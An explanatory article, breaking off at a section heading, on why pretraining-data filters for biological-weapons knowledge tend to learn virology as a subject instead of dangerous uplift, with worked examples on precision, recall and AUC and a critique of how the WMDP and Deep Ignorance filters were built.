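# Hazard filters that learn subject matter instead of dangerous uplift

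## What a hazard filter is asked to separate

A hazard filter is a rule or model meant to remove or block dangerous text. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use these filters to keep their models from learning or passing on knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Much of the published work concerns biology, where dangerous material is mixed in with a great deal of ordinary medicine. A filter aimed at biological weapons often learns to recognise virology instead. It then removes textbooks and vaccine papers, and lets through dangerous text that doesn't look like virology.

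A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of a huge corpus. If a developer filters the corpus before that stage, the model is never trained on the removed text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic did this. A classifier, here a model that reads a document and returns a score, rated every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team removed the documents that scored above a cut-off and trained a model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a matching model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

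In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) followed a similar plan for biology alone, on a corpus of about 410 million documents. Their two-stage version first checks documents against a blocklist of suspect terms, which takes little compute. Documents with at least two of the terms go on to a classifier, and the rest stay in the corpus without further checks.

The same kind of classifier can screen users' questions to a finished model and the model's answers. Wrongly flagging one of these blocks a single answer, while wrongly flagging a training document removes something the model could have learned from, and no user will see a refusal that reveals the mistake.

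### Uplift is a comparison

What makes a text dangerous in the first place? The usual answer is uplift: the increase in a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without the text or the model. For one person and one task it is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the text) − P(success without it)

Researchers who measure uplift build their studies around the second term. A co-author of the trial described below, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), asks whether a novice could use AI for laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform". A paper led by the think-tank RAND, whose abstract Signature Science (2026) reprints, defines such studies as measuring AI's effect on human performance "relative to a status quo".

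The same page can give different readers different amounts of uplift. If a page explains one difficult laboratory step, a working virologist already knows it and gains nothing. A complete beginner may also gain almost nothing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. Someone with laboratory training who is missing exactly that step could gain a lot, provided the page is detailed enough to follow. But if the page is also the first result of a web search, deleting it from one corpus changes little for anyone. O'Brien and colleagues concede that when a model with search tools can look up dangerous material, the user could probably have looked it up too.

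None of that is written on the page, and the page is all a filter gets.

### What a trial on people found

The largest public attempt to measure uplift in a physical laboratory shows how hard uplift is to guess. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

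The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four did in the group with language models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first group's success rate divided by the second's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is so wide that the result is consistent with models greatly reducing novices' success or more than doubling it.

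Almost nobody finished, so the trial provided little evidence on its main question. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A post hoc statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, though the trial neither ruled out nor established that there was no benefit.

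Most novices could not finish the laboratory tasks, contrary to what forecasters and experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues give the forecast for the core tasks as 27% with language models against 12% without. Written tests had also suggested that language models would help novices. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, novices with language models scored 28%, while leading experts averaged 22%.

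The result comes from mid-2025 models and may not hold for newer ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that later trials could find more uplift. If they are right, measured uplift could rise with a newer model even if the novices, the lab work and the biology stayed the same.

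An eight-week laboratory study with 153 people produced only an imprecise estimate of uplift, and the experts who tried to predict it were far off. A developer filtering hundreds of millions of documents cannot run that experiment on each one. Instead, a person or a model reads examples and labels the dangerous ones by guessing at their uplift, and the classifier learns to reproduce those labels.

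### Danger and subject are different questions

We can classify every document by whether it is dangerous and whether it belongs to the subject that people associate with the danger. Documents have one property without the other often enough that the table has a cell for each of the four combinations. It uses virology as the subject and invented counts for a corpus of 10,000 documents.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
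|---|---|---|
| **Inside virology** | A method for making a pathogen more dangerous (40 documents) | A lecture on how vaccines produce immunity (360 documents) |
| **Outside virology** | Advice on evading a supplier's safety checks that never mentions a virus (10 documents) | A football report (9,590 documents) |

A filter that has learned only to recognise virology would remove the whole top row and keep the whole bottom row. It would be right to remove the method and keep the football report, but wrong to remove the lecture and keep the advice on evading checks.

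This filter uses virology as a topical proxy, a subject that stands in for danger. When it wrongly removes the lecture, it causes benign-knowledge loss, meaning that a model trained on the filtered corpus lacks useful, harmless knowledge that the removed text taught. Keeping the advice is also a mistake because it leaves a residual hazard, which is dangerous text or knowledge that remains after filtering. Residual hazard can also include dangerous virology documents whose style or vocabulary is unusual enough that the filter misses them.

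People will disagree about where some documents belong. Chen and colleagues point out that general scientific know-how can help both malicious and legitimate users, and they leave open how far any filter can target only the harmful part. This blurs the line between the columns. The line between the rows is mostly clear, since most readers can agree on whether a paper is about viruses.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

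A false positive is a harmless document that the filter flags, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it passes. Two rates measure these errors: precision, the share of flagged documents that are dangerous, and recall, the share of dangerous documents that the filter flags.

In the invented corpus of 10,000 documents, the virology filter flags 400, of which 40 are dangerous, so its precision is 10%. The corpus contains 50 dangerous documents, so the filter's recall is 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all documents it classifies correctly, is 96.3%, but almost entirely because it leaves football reports unflagged. The filter cannot tell dangerous virology documents from harmless ones, and this can't be seen from its accuracy or recall.

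O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on one test set. On another, to which they had added web documents that the same blocklist had flagged, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%. Precision depends heavily on which harmless documents the tester includes, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what they were. In both tests, any document counted as "dangerous" if it resembled a particular collection of biology papers, which is a weaker standard than uplift.

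A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a text counts as dangerous. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also more harmless text. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The two numbers come from different classifiers, so they are not directly comparable. At 0.0105, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

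Raising the threshold fixes a filter that removes too much only if the score tracks danger. In the invented corpus, the developer could raise the threshold until the filter removes just the 200 documents that look most like virology. If looking like virology has nothing to do with being dangerous within the subject, about 20 of those 200 will be dangerous. Precision is still 10%, and recall has dropped from 80% to 40%. The filter now lets through 180 more harmless documents and 20 more dangerous ones, the same result the developer would expect from sparing virology papers at random.

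### The two tests behind most of the results

Researchers usually judge a filter by giving the resulting model two multiple-choice tests of its knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of a test that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with sets of papers for a model to forget or retain. Its 1,273 questions cover topics such as the history of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of viruses. To avoid publishing a dangerous exam, Li and colleagues tested stand-in knowledge, meaning harmless facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous ones. They sort knowledge into three kinds: general biology, which a model should keep; the stand-in material, which the test covers; and knowledge of actual weapons, which they hope will disappear along with the stand-in material.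 Their diagram labels the stand-in material for biology with the name of a subject, "expert-level virology".

On their account, a low score means that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score does not mean a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to put the facts together. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks in tests of this general kind are no longer informative for the strongest current models. WMDP-Bio remains useful for small research models, which most filtering experiments use.

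MMLU is a general knowledge test with 57 sections, from law and philosophy to the sciences. Researchers use it to check that a filter has not damaged a model's other knowledge. It has sections on high-school biology, college biology, medical genetics and virology, so in principle it can also detect the loss of harmless knowledge close to the filter's target.

How well unlearning spares harmless knowledge depends on which sections of MMLU one looks at. Li and colleagues tested this method, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. One model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Its college biology score held up, but its virology score dropped because the method had removed introductory virology along with the material standing in for hazardous knowledge. This loss had little effect on the overall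 MMLU score, which averages 57 sections.

For their main results, O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two parts, one with no biology and one with only high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because those sections overlap with WMDP-Bio. That is a fair reason, but a filter that uses virology as a proxy for hazard would remove harmless virology first, and a model could lose all of that knowledge with little change in either score.

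## Why subject matter is easier to learn than danger

A developer trains a classifier by giving it labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match the labels. Learning any pattern that separates the examples labelled "dangerous" from the rest will reduce its error, whether or not the developer intended it. If nearly all the "dangerous" examples are about viruses and nearly all the others are not, the classifier can do well just by recognising virology.

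*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures of this sort to shortcuts, decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In one example, a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. A filter that recognises virology works in much the same way, because the subject indicates how common dangerous documents are in that part of the corpus but not which ones are dangerous.

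Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped positions. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape mattered and position didn't, so more images of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and a test on such images wouldn't have revealed the problem.

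Hazard data invite this kind of shortcut for four reasons.

### Dangerous examples cluster in a few subjects

Much of the text that could help someone start a pandemic is about viruses. Li and colleagues built WMDP-Bio mainly around agents that spread from one person to another, because they believe most of the emerging risk lies there. Three of its six categories cover dual-use virology, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) and pathogens enhanced to have pandemic potential. Together these hold 866 of the 1,520 questions in their breakdown, or 57%. (That breakdown apparently predates the cut to 1,273 questions.)

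Subject matter is real evidence of danger, and a classifier that ignored it would do worse, but most virology is harmless.

The way people collect examples adds to the clustering. Dangerous text is too rare to collect by reading at random, so collectors search where they expect to find it. Researchers who build detectors for online abuse have the same problem and have studied it longer. Offensive language makes up less than 3% of social media content, according to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), so dataset makers use methods such as text search to raise its share in their datasets. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes how some start from lists of hateful words and from topics known to attract abuse.

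*Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) cites a 2019 finding that soccer was almost exclusively associated with abusive language, purely because of the sampling procedure. In another dataset, described in the toxic-speech survey, one person wrote roughly 99% of the racist tweets. A classifier could have found nearly all of them by learning to recognise that person's writing.

### The harmless examples come from elsewhere

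A classifier also needs harmless examples, which researchers call negatives. The easiest way to get them is to sample the corpus at random, but a random sample contains very little virology.

Suppose 1% of the harmless documents in a corpus are about virology. A developer collects 100 dangerous virology papers and 100 random harmless documents, one of which happens to be about virology. In this training set, 100 of the 101 virology documents (99%) are dangerous, whereas in the full corpus only 1% of virology documents might be. Every label is correct, but the sampling makes virology look like almost certain evidence of danger.

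Once a classifier can recognise the subject, it has little left to learn from training. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is −ln(p) for each example, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. A classifier that gives every document a 50% chance of being dangerous has an average loss of 0.693. If it instead gives virology documents a 99% chance and everything else a chance near zero, its average loss falls to about 0.028. Recognising the subject has therefore removed 96% of the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from the one harmless virology document, which a large classifier can memorise. Geirhos and colleagues note that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

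Li and colleagues had a similar problem with unlearning, which also needs one set of texts to remove and another to protect. They used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, as the protected set. They attribute the model's loss of introductory virology knowledge to this choice. Its score on the virology section of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. With Wikitext as the protected set, the method cannot precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep.

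### Single words reveal the subject

A virology paper names viruses, proteins and laboratory techniques throughout, so a reader could tell what it is about from a tenth of the text.

Danger is much harder to detect from vocabulary. An inspector's checklist and a set of instructions for misuse could name the same organisms and equipment. A text becomes dangerous when it combines a harmful use with enough correct detail for someone to act on. Detail alone isn't enough, since a manual for making vaccines is full of it, and neither is harmful intent, which also appears in thrillers with a villain in a laboratory. Sometimes the dangerous combination only appears when a reader puts two distant passages together.

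A simple classifier that adds up points for each word can't represent such a combination. It would give the vaccine manual almost as many points as the instructions for misuse. Modern classifiers read words in context, so they could in principle learn the difference. But standard training methods tend to produce simple functions, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Here, a simple function that detects subject matter already fits nearly every training example.

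Subject matter is also easier to learn because it is visible throughout a document. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) planted artificial cues in text to see whether classifiers would rely on them. It placed a marker before every occurrence of common words such as "the" and "of", rather than once at the start, because ordinary training has more difficulty ignoring a cue that is spread over the whole text. The vocabulary of a scientific field is naturally spread through a document in the same way.

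In work on abuse detection, *Hidden behind the obvious* distinguishes abuse from merely offensive language and finds that abuse is less likely to contain the telltale keywords. Searching for those keywords therefore gave researchers more offensive posts, but a smaller share of them were abusive. A search for suspect biological terms could go wrong in the same way, collecting a lot of technical virology and missing dangerous text in plainer words.

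### Annotators fall back on the subject

All of this assumes the labels are right, but uplift is hard to label because it depends on the reader as well as the text. Even the experts who forecast the laboratory trial misjudged the uplift, though they only had to predict an average over many people. An annotator with a few minutes per document will probably answer an easier question, such as whether the text looks like the kind of science that worries people.

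Better labels would be expensive. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 to develop 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each checked by at least two experts, or about $55 per question. At that price, labels for 100,000 documents would cost about $5.5 million. This estimate is rough because labelling a document differs from writing a question, but judging what a whole paper would enable someone to do also takes time.

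Developers can have a language model label the data, but the labels then depend on what they ask it. For the cybersecurity half of their work, Li and colleagues had a model rate passages from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "very detailed technical content related to offensive cybersecurity practices", and kept those that scored at least 9. They told the model to reject textbooks and other material that mention hacking without enough detail to carry it out. This improves on labelling by subject alone because the rating also takes account of detail, but it doesn't measure whether a passage would let anyone do something they couldn't do before.

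Errors caused by labelling documents by subject are easy to miss when the same annotators also label the test set. Suppose they read 10,000 virology documents and mark 2,000 as dangerous because they look technical, and these include all 100 that are actually dangerous. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly would have a precision of 5%, but the developer would measure 100% on a test set labelled the same way.

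Collecting more labels from the same people won't fix this. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) cites Gardner and colleagues (2021), who showed that systematic annotation biases make misleading correlations more pronounced as datasets grow.

### A virology filter on a million documents

Dangerous text is rarer in real corpora than in the earlier example of 10,000 documents, which makes a subject filter look even better. In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 are about virology, and 100 of those are dangerous. Another 20 dangerous documents are outside virology, for a total of 120.

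The filter flags every virology document and nothing else. It catches 100 of the 120 dangerous documents, for a recall of 83%. It also flags 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 1%. It classifies 990,080 documents correctly, for an accuracy of 99.0%, but a filter that flags nothing at all would have an accuracy of 99.99%.

Researchers often prefer a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare dangerous documents are. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

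The virology filter gives only two scores, "virology" and "not virology". The dangerous document scores higher when it is about virology and the harmless one isn't, which happens with probability 0.833 × 0.990, or about 0.825. The two documents tie with probability 0.173, and ties count half, which adds another 0.087. The AUC is therefore about 0.91, which many developers would be pleased with.

Within virology, the filter gives every document the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The filter has no within-subject discrimination, meaning it cannot separate dangerous from harmless text on the same subject. Its overall AUC is high because most harmless documents are about other subjects, and it is easy to tell a dangerous virology paper from a recipe.

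A filter that has learned subject matter instead of danger can still do well on a badly chosen test. Suppose a filter flags everything about virology, and the developer tests it on 100 dangerous virology papers and 100 random harmless documents, about one of which is on virology. The filter will get about 199 of the 200 right, because it will be wrong only about the harmless virology document.

| | Whole corpus | Virology only | Test of 200 documents |
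|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 1% | 99.5% |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The same filter produced all three columns. Precision rises from 1% to 99% because the test contains only one harmless virology document, while the corpus contains 9,900. Recall rises to 100% because the test includes none of the 20 dangerous documents outside virology. If the developer drew the training set the same way, as is common, the test shows that the classifier learned its training data, but not whether it learned to recognise danger.

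### How the WMDP paper sets were built

The best-known public labels for this task are two sets of papers that Li and colleagues released from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the "forget" set and 66,360 in the "retain" set. Li and colleagues meant the sets for unlearning, but they also look suitable for training a classifier, and O'Brien and colleagues used them to train their filter.

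The forget set includes the papers that the question writers used to produce WMDP-Bio. These papers are published research, and the questions deliberately cover harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. A paper's inclusion therefore shows that it was relevant to a question, but nobody assessed how much uplift it would give a reader. The set also has about 19 papers for every question in the final test, so it may include many that the writers didn't use.

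For the retain set, Li and colleagues sampled papers from across general biology. They excluded everything in the forget set and used keywords to filter out papers on the six categories of WMDP-Bio questions, which include dual-use virology and viral vector research.

Some gene therapies use a viral vector to deliver a working gene to a patient, and Li and colleagues say this research has significant medical benefits. A harmless paper on the subject belongs in the forget set if the question writers used it. If they didn't, the keywords would tend to keep it out of the retain set, so it would appear in neither. Harmless work on viral vectors can therefore enter the data only with the label meant for hazardous material, unless the keywords miss it.

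Both sets consist of scientific papers from the same database, so genre and general style don't distinguish them. This is good practice because it removes one kind of shortcut, but it leaves topic as the main remaining difference. A classifier that learned to recognise the six topics would score very well on these labels.

The exclusion makes more sense for unlearning, its original purpose. Li and colleagues found that unlearning worked better when the protected text was very different from the text to forget, because similar text could reteach the model what it had just lost. They therefore used Wikitext and left their own retain set for others to try. A classifier, however, needs to see both harmless and dangerous virology to learn where one ends and the other begins.

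Outsiders can't easily tell how many harmless papers the keywords removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that Li and colleagues didn't share their list of excluded terms or say which papers led to which questions.

The cybersecurity sets have a similar gap. Li and colleagues collected the forget passages from the code-sharing site GitHub with search terms for offensive security, then had the model keep only the most detailed ones. They collected the retain passages with terms such as "databases" and "web development". An introductory lecture on defending a network would usually be in neither set.

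### When a classifier does not take the shortcut

A classifier won't necessarily rely on a misleading correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on two widely used text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, "never" appears disproportionately often in contradictions. A language model proposed surface patterns like this, and the researchers kept those with a statistically reliable link to a label. They had a model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed.

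Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six, though both had learned from the same data. When they ran the same procedure on classifiers of positive and negative reviews, they found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. These patterns are small cues in short texts, which are quite different from the subject of a whole document. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer a filter's behaviour from its training data alone.

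The shortcut works poorly when the training set includes enough harmless text from the same subject. The earlier training set had 100 dangerous virology papers and 100 harmless documents. The table shows how well a classifier could do by looking only at the subject, as more of the harmless documents come from virology.

| Harmless documents that are about virology | Best accuracy from subject alone | Share of the loss that subject alone removes |
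|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 99.5% | 96% |
| 10 of 100 | 95% | 76% |
| 50 of 100 | 75% | 31% |
| 100 of 100 | 50% | 0% |

With ten harmless virology documents, the classifier can still remove most of the loss by recognizing the subject. With fifty, recognizing the subject leaves more than two thirds of the loss, and the classifier can reduce the rest only by finding something that differs between dangerous and harmless virology. The bottom row is impractical, since a classifier that had never seen a recipe or a football report might label one either way. A developer wants harmless documents on both virology and other topics, with enough on virology that the loss stays high if the classifier ignores them.

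Experiments elsewhere support this, with modest effects. Ravuru and Srivastava rebalanced their training examples so that each pattern appeared equally often with every label, then retrained the classifiers. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to make classifiers that rely on such patterns fail. In abuse detection, some datasets linked vocabulary associated with particular racial groups to abuse. Adding harmless sentences with the same vocabulary reduced this bias "to some extent", according to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020).

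O'Brien and colleagues partly filled the gap in the WMDP sets by adding web documents that their blocklist flagged, including 53,051 training documents that a language model judged harmless. These documents at least share some vocabulary with the papers in the forget set.

*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) recommends sorting a collection into topics automatically and having a person inspect the result before annotation begins. Developers of a hazard filter can look for the gap this way, by counting the harmless documents in each subject where the dangerous ones cluster.

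Harmless text on the same subject as the dangerous examples can still leave other shortcuts open. If the dangerous examples were all journal papers and the harmless virology all came from textbooks, a classifier could succeed by learning to recognise textbooks. Researchers call harmless examples matched negatives when they match the dangerous ones in both subject and genre. But no choice of negatives will help if the annotators marked documents as dangerous because of their subject, since the correct answer according to the labels would then be the subject itself.

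## How keyword lists, trained classifiers and model judges take up the subject

A developer can build a hazard filter from a list of keywords, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a large language model that judges each document against written instructions. O'Brien and colleagues combined all three. They had a language model write a keyword list, used the list to select web documents, had the same model label them, and trained a classifier partly on those labels. A keyword list that favours virology therefore affects what the classifier learns.

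### Drawing up a keyword list

The keyword list came from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set. O'Brien and colleagues gave each paper to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it to list the paper's specialised terms. They told the model to skip everyday words and words common to many sciences, and to focus on terms that would "help identify the specific scientific subject matter". These instructions selected words for their subject matter, which a word can identify without having any connection to harm.

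Next, Llama checked each term on its own against a list of risk topics, which the researchers withheld from publication, and kept any term related to at least one topic. This check can discard words with no link to biological risk, but it can't distinguish a dangerous use of a word from a harmless one, because Llama is given only the word.

Finally, the researchers compared how often each term appeared in the forget papers and in general biology papers. Their two descriptions of this ratio don't quite match, but they state clearly that forget papers account for at least 40% of the occurrences of every term on the final list. They chose the 40% threshold after trying several values on labelled documents set aside for tuning. The final list has 6,178 terms.

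A published random sample of 100 terms contains many viruses, but also a lot of ordinary laboratory vocabulary. A paper on breast cancer could mention all five of these terms from the sample: firefly luciferase (an enzyme that researchers use to make cells glow), Taq DNA polymerase (which copies DNA in routine tests), a standard liquid for growing cells, a commercial kit for extracting DNA, and "bioinformatics" (an entire field).

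### What the 40% cut-off lets through

A term can pass the cut-off even if it occurs mostly in general biology. For example, a term that appears in 400 forget papers and 600 general ones stays on the list, because 40% of the papers that contain it are forget papers.

To reach the 40% cut-off, a term must be about 2.6 times as common in the forget papers as in the harmless ones. A term equally common in both would have a share of only about 20%, because the harmless side of the training data has about 59,000 original documents, nearly four times as many as the forget side. Passing the cut-off shows only that scientists working on the forget subjects use the term more often than other biologists do. Virologists use luciferase a lot, which is probably why it passed.

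The share would also be much lower in the literature as a whole. If general biology outnumbered the forget subjects by 50 to 1, only about 5% of the papers containing the term in this example would be on those subjects.

Requiring two listed terms would help more if the terms occurred independently, but laboratory terms occur together. A team that uses luciferase has usually grown cells in a dish and copied some DNA, so finding a second term often adds little information.

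Small differences in wording also matter. The researchers told Llama to leave out "coronavirus" because the pandemic had made the word common, but the published sample includes "coronaviruses".

In the main pretraining corpus, 8.42% of documents (about 34.5 million) contained enough blocklist terms to be flagged. The share was 9.36% in the final training stage, which contains more scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues' "strong filter" used the blocklist alone and removed all of these documents.

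The blocklist also ignores length, so two listed terms count the same in a 600-page textbook as in a two-page protocol. Chen and colleagues built a keyword filter that instead measures how densely the names on its list occur, so a passing mention counts for less in a long document. But density has its own topical bias, because a review of virus families names viruses in every paragraph, while a set of instructions might name one once and then call it "the sample".

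### Training a classifier on the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a newer relative of the text classifier BERT, to spare some of the documents that the blocklist catches. Their pipeline diagram illustrates this aim with a sentence about covering one's cough, which the blocklist catches because it contains the word "pathogens" and the classifier keeps. The version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 describes the same design.

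The training set had 198,184 documents from several sources. Positive documents are those that the classifier should learn to flag.

| Source | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Original labelled documents | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The original positive examples are the forget papers. The negatives include general biology, texts on economics, law and physics, and documents on offensive cybersecurity from the WMDP forget set. Labeling the non-biology texts negative makes sense for a biology filter, but it means the labels record whether a text belongs to certain biological subjects, and a hacking guide gets the same label as a law textbook. O'Brien and colleagues openly describe their goal as removing "data related to unwanted topics".

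Nearly all the original documents were scientific papers, but the classifier would also have to recognise the same knowledge in lectures, articles and exam questions. The researchers therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite every forget paper in each of these three forms, along with a sample of the general biology papers. They instructed the model to keep all the technical terminology and data in the lectures and articles.

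Rewriting documents in different styles makes it harder for the classifier to rely on genre. It also makes the subject a more dependable cue, because the vocabulary stays the same while the style changes. The rewriting may also have given the classifier a new shortcut. About 71% of the rewritten documents are positive, compared with 34% of the whole training set, so prose that sounds like Llama's is weak evidence for a positive label.

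### Where the harmless virology came from

O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and it labeled about 11% positive. From the other 89%, the classifier can learn that a page may contain several suspect terms and still be negative, which it could hardly have learned from the WMDP papers alone.

However, the labels depend on the instructions, which told Llama to mark a document as positive if it related to any of the listed topics, to treat borderline texts as positive, and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. Llama would therefore tend to label a harmless technical paper on COVID as positive, and the negatives on the same subject would tend to be news stories and other non-technical pages. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to distinguish technical virology from casual mentions of viruses, but not dangerous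 technical virology from the harmless kind.

The researchers had also adjusted the instructions until Llama's answers agreed well with labelled documents set aside for tuning. Many of those labels came from the forget and retain sets, so Llama's labels weren't an independent check on the boundary between them.

### One flagged passage condemns the document

ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens (words and word fragments) at a time, or roughly 6,000 English words. O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

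Removing a whole document when any part of it is flagged catches a dangerous passage buried in a long harmless text. But a medical textbook with one technical chapter on viruses could then lose its chapters on heart disease and nursing too.

Longer documents also have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of n chunks with probability

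1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a 20-chunk book of about 120,000 words, that is 18%. The true figure would probably be lower, because chunks of the same book resemble each other and their errors won't be independent, but it would still rise with the book's length.

### Two thresholds for the same classifier

O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier at two thresholds, 0.0105 and 0.5. If its score were an accurate probability, the lower threshold would remove any document with more than about a 1 in 95 chance of being positive. The table gives the results for the final training stage.

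| Filter | Share of all documents removed | Share of blocklisted documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 100% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% |

At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier returned nearly half of the blocklisted documents to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the rest with other documents that had passed the same two-step filter, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

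In the main pretraining corpus, the filter with the 0.5 threshold removed 0.94% of documents, or about 11% of those that the blocklist had flagged. Llama had marked almost exactly the same share of blocklisted web pages as positive. This match is what one would expect if the classifier had mostly learned to reproduce Llama's judgments, though it doesn't prove that the classifier and Llama picked the same kinds of documents.

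The share was higher in the final stage, where about 35% of documents come from a collection of academic papers. A filter that detected danger might also find more to remove there, so the difference doesn't show whether the classifier was detecting danger or subject matter.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) lists three false alarms by a classifier that screens proteins. One protein comes from tick saliva and is useful in research on blood thinners. Another is an antimicrobial from a disease-causing bacterium, and the third is a bacterial protein that researchers study to understand inflammation. The paper attributes the errors to the bad reputation of the organisms these proteins come from. Three cases are too few to establish the cause, but they are consistent with a classifier that reacts more to where a protein comes from than to what it does.

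### Six ways to score a document

Anthropic's team tried a wider range of methods. Chen and colleagues compared six, counting two versions of one method separately.

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Named entities | Measures how densely names from a list of sensitive terms occur |
| FastText | Combines learned values for words and pairs of adjacent words |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Checks whether a model trained further on harmful documents predicts the text better than the original model |
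| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes a similar comparison using a model with harmful documents in its prompt |
| Prompted constitution | Asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether the text violates written rules |
| Fine-tuned constitution | Uses a small language model trained on labelled examples |

Holdout loss is the least obvious of these. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. One can write the score as

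score = log(perplexity under the original model) − log(perplexity under the specialised model)

A high score means that training on harmful documents made the text easier to predict. Those documents teach a model the vocabulary of their field along with their dangerous content, so the specialised model will probably also be better at predicting a harmless toxicology review, which contains many similar sentences. Comparing the specialised model with one trained on harmless toxicology, instead of with the original model, should cancel out much of this effect.

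The two constitutional methods start from a constitution, a document that defines what counts as harmful. In the first, the developer puts the constitution in a large model's prompt along with each text to be judged. In the second, a language model generates many examples for each category in the constitution, and the developer trains a smaller classifier on them. The smaller classifier takes much less compute to run, which matters for a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents.

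### How a rubric becomes a topical judgment

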